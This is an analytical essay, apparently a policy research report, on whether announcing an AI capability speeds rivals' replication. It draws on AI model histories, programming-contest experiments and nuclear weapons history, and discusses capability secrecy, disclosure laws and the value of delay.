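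The two followers would diverge only if the leader stopped giving anything away. After a year, the first would still be four months behind, while the second would have fallen another 6 points behind, for a total gap of 11 points, or almost nine months. Withholding a model for a few months provides a short version of this test, but it is useful only if analysts know what the lag would otherwise have been. If the usual lag of four to seven months holds, a Chinese open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. A match in that period would be no evidence that the announcement helped, but a much earlier one would need explaining.

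DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. That is within the ordinary range of lags, so the delay alone does not show that the announcement sped DeepSeek up. Lags also depend on when the leader chooses to publish. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so a lag counted from the announcement understates how far ahead Anthropic was.

### GPT-3, whose method was public

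OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 that gave the model's size, its design, the mixture of training text and the results of smaller versions. OpenAI offered access to selected customers from June, but developers did not yet commonly train on a competitor's outputs. Rivals therefore knew that the method worked and had most of the details needed to reproduce it.

Having the GPT-3 paper did not make its followers faster than DeepSeek was in replicating o1. DeepMind's Gopher came 7 months after GPT-3, and Meta's OPT-175B came 23 months after. The followers still needed computing power, which was the main obstacle in Cottier's 2022 study. Meta's training run used nearly a thousand processors, of an older type than DeepSeek's, and almost eight times the processor-hours that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also already had a base model when o1 appeared, while GPT-3's followers had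 to train one from scratch.

The sizes of several later models also show that their developers were responding to GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Meta's model has the same number, Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, has 178 billion, and BLOOM, from an international group of volunteers, has 176 billion. Developers working separately would be unlikely to choose sizes within 2% of one another, and Meta said openly that it aimed to match GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher, by contrast, has 280 billion weights, as one might expect of a project that developed separately.

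### Which followers were responding

| Capability shown | Clues to the method | Next developer | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Detailed paper | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months | Better than GPT-3 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Detailed paper | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months | About equal |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Main features of the design | RoseTTAFold | 6.5 months | Close, but less accurate |
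| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | A few general remarks | Google's Deep Think | 2 days | Equal |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | A few general remarks | DeepSeekMath-V2 | About 4 months | Equal score under easier conditions |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General improvement credited | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Under 2 months | Completed the same attack, weaker elsewhere |

RoseTTAFold is the best case of replication prompted by a demonstration. Its developers said the demonstration prompted their work, which began from the features DeepMind had disclosed, and they did not need the system's outputs. They learned of those features within a day of the news, and the disclosure was far more specific than anything OpenAI said about o1. The case therefore shows that a strong follower can get close without outputs, but not how well the group would have done with the news alone. OPT-175B was also a deliberate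 replication, but of a published method.

Google's Olympiad result and GPT-5.5 are parallel inventions, and Gopher is mostly one. In these cases the next developer was a large company that already had the hardware, the staff and a similar research programme, and news of the leader's result came too late to help it much. In the earlier formula, T(P) and T(P, F) were nearly equal for that company, so the saving from the signal was small.

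DeepSeekMath-V2 lies between the two groups. Google's result gave DeepSeek a reason to believe that a model could learn to check proofs, and perhaps to spend more on the attempt, but DeepSeek's earlier work on proofs suggests that it was already working toward this. DeepSeek's internal records could show whether work on the verifier began before 19 July 2025. If it did, the announcements can at most have sped it up.

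## Evidence from outside AI: programming contests and nuclear weapons

An AI company learns of a rival's success along with hints, published papers and often the rival's product, so it is hard to tell whether the news itself or the other information helped. Programming contests can separate the two because the organisers decide what competitors see, and can show them a score while hiding the program that earned it. The history of nuclear weapons was not a controlled experiment, but it is the usual comparison when people argue that a secret is lost once somebody proves the thing can be done.

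### The MATLAB contests

MathWorks, which makes the MATLAB programming language, ran 19 online contests between 1998 and 2012. One asked for a program that filled a CD with songs as completely as possible, and another for routes that let robots survey the most ground on Mars. The problems were too large to solve perfectly within a week, so competitors kept looking for better approximations. MathWorks ran every entry on its own computer and scored it automatically. Winners received prizes such as T-shirts.

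In the early contests, everyone could see every entry's code, author and score at all times. Anyone could change a line in the best program and resubmit it under their own name. Gulley (2016), in *Patterns of Innovation*, calls such small improvements tweaks and new approaches leaps. He notes that a competitor could tweak the leading entry without understanding it, by replacing a slow line with a faster one that did the same job.

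From 2004 the organisers divided each contest into three stages.

| Stage | Time | What competitors could see |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Day 1 | No scores and no code by others |
| Twilight | Day 2 | Some information on scores, and no code by others |
| Daylight | Day 3 to the end | All scores and all code |

Accounts of twilight differ. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) say in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* that competitors learned only how their own entries ranked. In their announcement for the May 2005 contest, which Poh (2005) posted as *MATLAB Programming Contest*, the organisers promised that all scores would be visible. The rules may have varied from year to year. Under either account, competitors in twilight could learn that somebody had done better but not how, which is close to learning only that a result is feasible.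 In daylight they got the winning program itself, which is closer to getting a rival AI company's code and weights than to seeing its model's answers.

### What opening the code did

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, used 45,914 entries from these contests to test whether visible solutions speed up progress. They counted how often someone set a new best score. They compared the first two days of the later contests, when code was hidden, with the first two days of the early contests, which were fully open. They also compared the hidden and open phases of the same contests. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new best scores as hidden ones over the same interval.

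The comparison within contests is probably more convincing, because the competitors and the problem stay the same. Records also tend to come more easily at the start of a contest, before many people have improved the leading entry, so the hidden phase should have had an advantage because it came first.

But the figure does not isolate the effect of a feasibility signal, because Yin and Wang treated darkness and twilight as a single closed phase, which combines days with and without scores. According to Miu and colleagues, competitors in darkness did not learn even their own scores, so some of the slower progress may come from working without feedback, though in 2005 at least they could download a set of test problems and try their programs at home.

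Counting records also exaggerates the benefit of open code, because a competitor can set a record by making the leading program a fraction of a second faster. Miu and colleagues studied the open phases and found 16 successful tweaks for every successful leap. On a common scale, the average tweak improved the best score by 0.0003 and the average leap by 0.0033. Sixteen tweaks therefore added about 0.0048, and the one leap added 0.0033, or roughly 40% of the total. Improvements of both kinds varied enormously in size, so the share is only a rough guide. Still, a 2.3-fold increase in records probably reflects a smaller increase in progress.

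The period when code was hidden is more informative about the signal. Miu and colleagues measured how many lines each pair of programs shared. While competitors could see only their own entries, most pairs had almost nothing in common. Once the code was open, half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the leading entry at the time. Rankings and scores did not draw people towards the same solution, and it is hard to see how they could have.

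The discussion under the 2005 announcement includes a small example of this. The task was to write rules for a colony of ants collecting sugar. After the code became public, Nick Howe, one of the strongest performers in the hidden stages, wrote that it was humbling to see others' good ideas when he could not think of another way to do it. He also noted that the three leading programs he had watched, including his own, seemed to differ in style. If the scores were visible as promised, he had known for a day that better solutions existed, but knowing this had not led him to them.

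### Scoreboards without solutions

Many data-science contests on Kaggle run for months with a public table of scores and private code. Yin and Wang compared record holders in closed contests of this type with the other competitors. The record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for the others fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts so far.

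That is the rate to expect from people guessing independently. If n attempts are all random draws from the same range, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/n. After 1,000 attempts, the chance is a tenth of what it was after 100. In Yin and Wang's model, a competitor who can refine the leading solution sets records at a rate that falls only as 1/ln n, which is a drop of one third between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

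The competitors who could see the score to beat therefore set records about as often as they would have if seeing it had not helped them. This is evidence against a strong effect of the signal, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Record holders were not randomly assigned and may simply be better at the task. Counting only records also ignores teams that climbed from far behind to just below the leader, whereas an AI company that did the same would have a product to sell.

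Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest site, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Participants had two weeks to write a program for labelling genetic sequences. In one group, about 244 people, all submitted code was visible to the others immediately. In the second, the code stayed hidden until the end, and in the third it was hidden for the first week and open for the second. At TopCoder's insistence, the people whose code was hidden could still see everybody's scores and ranks.

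| | Code hidden | Hidden, then open | Code open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The group with hidden code had a scoreboard and made three times as many attempts as the group with open code, but its best program was much worse. Its members kept trying a wide range of approaches, including poor ones. In the open group, every submission used an approach that ranked in the better half of all those tried in the experiment. In the terms used earlier for AI companies, the gap between 71 and 100 measures how much a usable solution helped people who already had the signal.

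When code was open, fewer people took part, and those who did reported working 10 hours on average instead of 14. Economic models predict this temptation to let others do the work, and it appeared even though half of the open group's prize money went to people whose code others had reused. The median score did not rise, so the benefit went mainly to competitors near the top.

Boudreau and Lakhani ran each arrangement only once, with the mixed group as a partial check. They warn against concluding that open code generally gives better results, but expect the trade-off between effort and reuse to carry over to other settings. For the question of feasibility, the larger limitation is that every group saw scores. With no comparison group that was unaware of the others' results, the experiment cannot be used to measure the effect of seeing others' scores.

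An experimenter could fill that gap cheaply by randomly assigning competitors to learn nothing about their rivals, see their rivals' scores, or see their rivals' code. All competitors would need to see their own scores, which the darkness stage of the MATLAB contests did not allow. Even a well-run experiment would be more informative about some parts of AI research than others.

### How far a one-week puzzle resembles AI research

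Tuning a known method to a benchmark looks much like a MATLAB contest. In both, progress is measurable, people borrow heavily from the current best system, and most improvements are small. Yin and Wang also examined 385 AI tasks with public results and found the same pattern as in the contests, with long periods of no progress and clusters of new records.

A company deciding in the summer of 2024 whether to spend a year on reinforcement learning did not know whether the method would work at all. In a programming contest, by contrast, any program that runs gets a score, so the only uncertainty is how much better the next one can be. Miu and colleagues point out that the contests also did not allow new functions, so competitors could only do the same job better. Learning that a score can rise from 80 to 90 removes much less doubt than o1 did, so contests probably understate the value of the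 signal to an AI company.

The contests also leave out the decision that a public demonstration affects most, which is whether to fund an attempt. Competitors risk only an evening's work, so they need no budget or manager's approval. MathWorks ran every entry on the same machine, while AI companies own very different numbers of processors. A week is also too short for staff to change employers or for somebody to publish a helpful paper. Contests do isolate the last part of the problem, finding the method once people have decided to look for it. At that stage, a score alone seems to help little, while seeing the solution helps a great deal.

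### Did the first explosion give away the secret?

The atomic bomb is the standard example of the opposite view. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the most important fact about atomic explosives was that they exist, and that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. If he was right, the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 put scientists in other countries about halfway to building a bomb of their own.

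On 12 August the American government followed the news with an account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, now known as the Smyth Report. It explained the physics of fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that releases the bomb's energy. It also described the main ways the project had obtained fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that a bomb needs, including separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium and making plutonium in a reactor. The report left out most of the engineering and did not describe implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium.

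Part of the report's purpose was to settle what scientists on the project could discuss in public. But it also gave foreign governments a list of routes that had worked, about as specific as what DeepMind told its competitors about AlphaFold 2. Anyone who began a bomb project after mid-August 1945 knew that a bomb was possible and had clues about how to build one, so the early nuclear cases are no better than o1 for separating the effects of the two.

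### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but its bomb project began before that demonstration. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission and wrote to Stalin that the silence pointed to secret work. Soviet intelligence had obtained British documents on the feasibility of a bomb, and a laboratory under Igor Kurchatov was working on the problem from 1943. Flyorov's inference illustrates Bostrom's warning that an adversary may notice an attempt at secrecy and learn from it.

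The Soviet physicists also had much more to go on than the knowledge that an atomic bomb could work. Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a description of the plutonium weapon before anybody had tested it. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was essentially a copy. Kurchatov's colleagues had their own lighter, more powerful design, which they tested in 1951, but the government chose the American design first because it was known to work.

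Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the explosion, and the two effects are hard to separate. Hiroshima clearly raised the project's priority. Within two weeks Stalin had put Lavrentiy Beria, his chief of security, in charge of a special committee that could draw on nearly any resource in the country. Soviet scientists had long believed that a bomb was possible, and the news persuaded their government to fund one. In the earlier model of a company's decisions, this is the effect of belief on budget, which can be large even when the researchers themselves learn little.

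Much of the following four years went into finding uranium, building a reactor and extracting plutonium, because neither the explosion nor Fuchs's papers could supply those.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of two American nuclear weapons design centres, set out to learn how far a country without access to secrets could get using open literature. Analysts used the term "Nth country" for the next, unknown country to join the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France as a nuclear power. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, has published declassified reports describing how the experiment worked, along with a commentary.

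Livermore chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and later added Robert Selden, who stayed when Pipkorn left. None had designed a nuclear weapon. They had to design one with a yield large enough to matter militarily, using only unclassified sources and the laboratory's computers. Supervisors communicated with them only in writing, because a facial expression could have revealed that they were on the right track.

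By the end of 1965 the team had a rough design for a plutonium implosion bomb, and in December 1966 it finished a draft of its final report, after about three person-years of work. The physicists had considered the simpler gun design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, and thought they could have finished it much sooner. They chose implosion because it used material more efficiently and was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory noted that a real government might care more about quick results. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, later told the team that its bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

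The report compared the team with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who had more people, more experience and some of the best physicists in the world. The newcomers had "the advantages of knowing that a bomb could be built" and two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. In the nuclear record, this is the closest statement to Wiener's claim from people who had been followers. But they did not estimate how much either advantage helped. Livermore could not isolate the effect of knowing that a bomb was possible, because any physicists it recruited would already have known.

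The censors also removed the list of what the team had read, so outsiders cannot judge how close the open literature came to describing a working bomb design. Dobson and Selden later mentioned that their sources included a 1960 report on the spread of nuclear weapons, and the declassified text refers to possible leaks of secret information in print. Some of what they found may therefore have been much more specific than general physics.

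The team was also far from typical. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, because Livermore hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They worked at a weapons laboratory, knew that their supervisors thought the task worth setting, and had computers that few countries could have bought in 1964.

One remark in the report suggests that knowing something is possible is of limited help. The team believed that its fission bomb was credible without a test, but it saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. The world had known since the 1950s that hydrogen bombs worked. China tested one in June 1967, 32 months after its first fission bomb, while France took eight and a half years, until August 1968. Both governments knew it was possible, so the difference must have another cause, such as priorities,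 people or ideas.

### A design is not a bomb

Newspapers have sometimes described the experiment as students building an atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein objected in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012) that a paper design is nothing compared with producing the fissile material, casting the explosives, shaping the parts and assembling the device without dying.

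An appendix to the Livermore report estimates what a hypothetical country would need to make five to ten weapons a year. To produce 50 kilograms of plutonium, it would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium, typically costing about $60 million. Running them would cost another $10 million a year for 100 tons of uranium and several hundred staff. A staff of 300 would work as many hours in four days as the three physicists had spent on the entire design. Production also took most of the money in the wartime American project, with about nine tenths of its roughly $2 billion going into factories and fissile material.

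A lack of skill is a separate obstacle. After the war, many people believed the bomb was a secret that a spy could carry on a few sheets of paper. Frank, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that passing on knowledge and understanding was much harder. Sociologists call such understanding tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and from experienced colleagues. The Soviet Union's use of Fuchs's material fits Frank's view, because Soviet physicists were capable of checking and understanding what he sent.

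### Gas centrifuges

In uranium enrichment, followers did build something. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 collects near the middle. The Manhattan Project studied the idea but dropped it in favour of enormous plants that used other methods. A government that followed the example of the Hiroshima bomb would have built such plants too. The demonstration showed that enrichment was possible, but it also pointed to an expensive method.

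Centrifuges became practical in the 1950s, largely through work in the Soviet Union by captured German and Austrian specialists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia and described it in reports that circulated openly until 1960, when the American government persuaded its allies to keep such work secret.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the history of national centrifuge programmes in the journal *International Security* in 2014. He concluded that a number of states had developed working centrifuges largely by themselves, often with small teams and modest industry, and that export controls had mattered less than governments assumed. Pakistan's programme, which relied on designs that A. Q. Khan took from a Dutch company, is better known but not typical.

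Kemp's cases are the best nuclear evidence that a determined follower can succeed without the leader's designs. They are weaker evidence that knowing something can be done is enough by itself, because Zippe's reports gave substantial clues about the method and the basic principle was in textbooks. Like the physicists at Livermore, these states knew the goal and had a useful literature, and so did DeepSeek and Moonshot after September 2024.

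### Material, computation and skill

An AI company's nearest equivalent to plutonium is a strong base model and the processors to train it further. DeepSeek had both before it trained R1, so it resembled a country that already ran a reactor and lacked only a weapon design. A company without a base model is like a government that has a finished design but no uranium.

Nuclear weapons and AI models differ in how useful their outputs are to someone trying to copy them. Fallout from an explosion can reveal something about the materials inside the bomb, but nobody can make a bomb from it. A language model's answers can be used to train a similar model. When a model's weights are open, anyone can also download a finished base model, whereas no government has ever been able to get a working reactor for free. These differences are why a small group can replicate AI methods but could only design a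 nuclear weapon.

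## Whether a developer could keep a capability's existence secret

The American government hid the atomic bomb from the public until it used one, although Soviet intelligence had found out years earlier. An AI company that wanted to keep rivals from learning that a capability was possible would need at least as much secrecy. It could use a new model in its own research, but it could not sell the model, publish its scores or let the people who knew about it talk. Hiding reasoning traces, as OpenAI did with o1, and blocking distillation protect other information but do not hide the capability's existence.

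### What silence costs

A developer that kept a capability secret would give up the revenue from selling it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. One of them, a startup founder, said that the leading developers need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue. However, a former researcher at one of those developers thought that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries, so a model that could do AI research might be worth more used in-house than sold.

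A developer therefore gives up a lot of revenue by keeping secret a model whose main skill is conversation, since the model earns nothing until people use it. The developer may lose little by keeping secret a model that speeds up its own research.

A company can also keep its strongest model private and sell weaker ones. A doctoral student in the study expected developers to train a large model, withhold it and distil it into cheaper models for customers. Rivals would see the cheaper models improve without knowing how good the original was.

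### How the news gets out

Developers choose whether to publish launch posts and benchmark scores, and they often publish scores for models that nobody can buy. When OpenAI announced its gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold that year below 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*. The markets used slightly stricter criteria, but the announcement clearly surprised many outsiders.

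OpenAI's staff then added clues in interviews. One told Scientific American that the team had increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, with surprising gains. *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast by OpenAI investor Sequoia Capital, disclosed that three researchers had done the final work in two months, building on the company's existing systems. A rival could conclude that the last stage needed few people once the general training was good. These disclosures were voluntary, because the researchers were proud of the result and the investor had reason to publicise it.

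Products also reveal capabilities. In spring 2024 OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o under a false name on a public site where people compare chatbots. Users soon noticed that it was unusually strong and guessed who had made it.

Press leaks can reveal the method as well as the goal. The reports about Q* in November 2023 contained little about how the model worked. But in July 2024, two months before o1, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a reasoning project called Strawberry, which used a special form of post-training and resembled STaR, a filtering method published in 2022. That was arguably a more specific clue to the method than anything in OpenAI's announcement of o1.

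A rumour is weaker evidence than a product, but it can still be enough to restart a project. In the earlier example, a company's belief that a method would work had fallen to 0.27 after two years of failure, and the project needed a belief of one third to break even. A rumour only twice as likely to arise if the method works as if it doesn't would raise that belief to 0.42.

### A false rumour that started a project

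In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said it heard on 1 September 2026 that two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, had been solved. The rumours and a recent jump in its internal model's performance prompted it to try all the open problems. One of these is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI's agents (copies of the model working on their own) reached a result on Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first of them started. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* puts the effort at roughly 10,000 agents and millions of dollars.

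The rumour was wrong. OpenAI traced it to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. On 15 August they had obtained a related result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster called it a personal collaboration, but some people took it to mean that Anthropic had solved Navier–Stokes, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026). Within 17 days, a private result had reached a competitor in exaggerated form. This false claim encouraged OpenAI to try something that worked, whereas the cold fusion claim led other laboratories to pursue something that did not.

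OpenAI may have received more than the rumour. Buckmaster said that OpenAI's proof used the approach his team had quietly chosen, and that the pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI denied looking at their data, but Buckmaster says it did not answer when he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI might also have tried the problem soon without the rumour, given how much its model had improved. The case is good evidence that such news spreads, but weaker evidence that the news alone was enough to lead to OpenAI's proof.

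### Results from a model nobody else could use

OpenAI has since shown what the same internal model can do, but has not let outsiders query it. In September it said that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not name them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems it had posed, a success rate of about 9% if each group counts as one problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is working to release the model. In August, a month before customers could use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had published ten results from an internal version of it in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

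The September claim was little more than a signal that the capability was feasible. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that some mathematicians complained they could not check it. The October release was more credible because outsiders could read the proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the solved problems initially came with proofs that a computer could check. A checked proof shows that the solution is correct, but not that the model found it without help. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others.

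The release also gave rivals clues about the method. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that most came from one prompt to one agent. A rival could infer that the results depended mainly on the model itself, not on thousands of cooperating agents. OpenAI withheld the model's name, training method and prompts, and summarised its reasoning for only ten results. However, thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line from the prompts that told the model to solve each problem even if it was "open".

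OpenAI published the manuscripts under an open-source licence, so a rival could train on them, but finished proofs leave out the failed attempts that make reasoning traces useful. The manuscripts may help more by showing which problems a model can solve, because a developer can then test its own model on them. It would have to make sure that its model had not already read the answers. OpenAI did not say which of the other problems its model had failed to solve, so rivals learned little about its limits.

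A developer that kept its models' mathematical results secret would have given up publicity. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes such results as an unusual form of marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying it needed such tests to improve its tools for science. The mathematicians were worried about their field, but if companies had agreed, rivals would also have lost this source of news about what models can do.

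### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU, California and New York all have disclosure rules for developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | What the developer reports | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model has passed a computing threshold; safety documents; serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | A list of the models and a summary of each one's training data |
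| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from using models in-house, normally every three months; serious incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer's safety framework, and a report when it releases a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer's safety framework, and the office's annual report |

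None of these laws requires a company to tell the public what an unreleased model can do. The EU law mostly leaves out research and testing before a model reaches the market. California's law comes closest because it covers models that a company uses only internally, but it exempts companies' reports about those models from public-records requests. It also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. Officials could therefore learn of a capability before rivals did, though each additional person who knows could leak it.

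The computing thresholds are a poor guide to new abilities. Under the EU law, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubted that this threshold would capture the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators stretched the definition of training. Because reinforcement learning can add little to the computation used to train a base model, a company whose model had already passed the threshold could give it a major new ability without passing another one.

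### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues asked participants whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. On a looser question, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use.

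The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that selling the model would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned limited computing power, since processors serving customers cannot also run the company's own research. Ten mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason against expecting secrecy. Three doubted that a company could keep its lead even if it tried, because staff change jobs, spies steal information and others make the same discovery.

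The sample was not random. The researchers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and professional contacts. They also used an AI model to sort the interviews into categories. The answers concern who will be able to use a model, not who will know it exists. OpenAI announced its mathematics model but kept it internal, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Participants also described a culture of boasting about capabilities, so companies may well do the same with models that can do AI research.

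### Whether governments should control the information

Caputo considered whether governments should restrict knowledge of algorithmic advances, which would let them act on a few developers and leave users alone. American nuclear law sets a precedent by treating information about weapon design as "born secret", or classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even outside government. But Caputo thought such controls were unlikely to work for long. Regulators would not know which ideas to restrict, researchers would have to register possible breakthroughs, and governments could abuse the power. He cited R1's appearance within months of o1 as evidence that outsiders can work out an advance from little information. He concluded that information control "should not be a main strategy", though he allowed for narrow exceptions in extremely dangerous fields.

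The o1 case supports only part of this argument. DeepSeek replicated o1 after OpenAI had demonstrated it, so the case shows how hard it is to protect a method once rivals know it works, but not what happens when the developer says nothing. The best evidence on that question, though inconclusive, is that no rival released a comparable model in the year or more before the announcement, when OpenAI already trusted the method.

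Others want stronger protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that stealing American laboratories' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the security of algorithmic secrets among the questions that developers and governments need to answer. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development. A halt would be harder to enforce if many people knew how to build a dangerous model.

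Both arguments are mainly about methods, such as training details and the results of failed experiments, which a company can protect without hiding that it succeeded. Barnett and Scher also describe a situation in which hiding success would be dangerous. Countries might deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage rival projects, but this deterrence would be stable only if they could see one another's progress. If they could not, governments would have to act on rumours, and OpenAI's response in September 2026 shows how quickly a false rumour can set off a large effort.

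In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed asking of each piece of research whether publishing it would help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and could use it, and on whether defenders can find and spread a remedy. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the manufacturer can send everyone a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that this reasoning may not carry over to AI, since some misuse exploits human weaknesses or social institutions, which nobody can patch.

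The same questions apply to announcing a capability as to publishing a research paper. News that a model can find software flaws gives defenders a reason to write patches quickly. No patch can protect against a model that gives its owner a large lead in AI research. Announcing such a model might still help governments prepare, but it would also encourage competitors to build their own.

### What a few months of silence are worth

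A common reply to Caputo is that a delay can be valuable even if secrecy always fails in the end. Defenders can use the time to fix software, and the developer can use it for testing. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. How much delay a company gains by staying silent depends on how much its rivals would have achieved without the news. If a rival works steadily either way, then

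extra delay = months of silence × (1 − T(P, F) / T(P))

In the earlier invented example, one company would need 24 months without the news and 14 with it. If the leader stays silent for six months, that company finishes a quarter of the work at its slower pace and the remaining three quarters at the faster one, which takes 10.5 months. It finishes after 16.5 months instead of 14, so six months of silence delays it by only two and a half months. The company that had already begun would need 13 months without the news and 12 with it, so the same silence delays it by about two weeks. A company that would not start without the news is delayed by the full six months.

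Silence works best against sceptics and worst against close rivals, who are probably the ones a leader worries about most. The leader also gives up six months of sales. Secrecy could still be worthwhile if the model speeds up the leader's own research, because a small lead might then grow. Six participants in the interview study feared that one company or country would move ahead this way, faster than anybody could catch up.

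Keeping a model secret would also stop outsiders from checking it. One participant called internal-only use "a big risk factor" because less would be known about what was happening. Almost all of those interviewed favoured measures that increase transparency, but they disagreed about fixed limits on what developers may build. Confidential reports such as California's give officials some of this information without revealing the capability to competitors. But outside researchers cannot test a model they don't know exists, and the officials must rely largely on the developer's own assessment of the risk.
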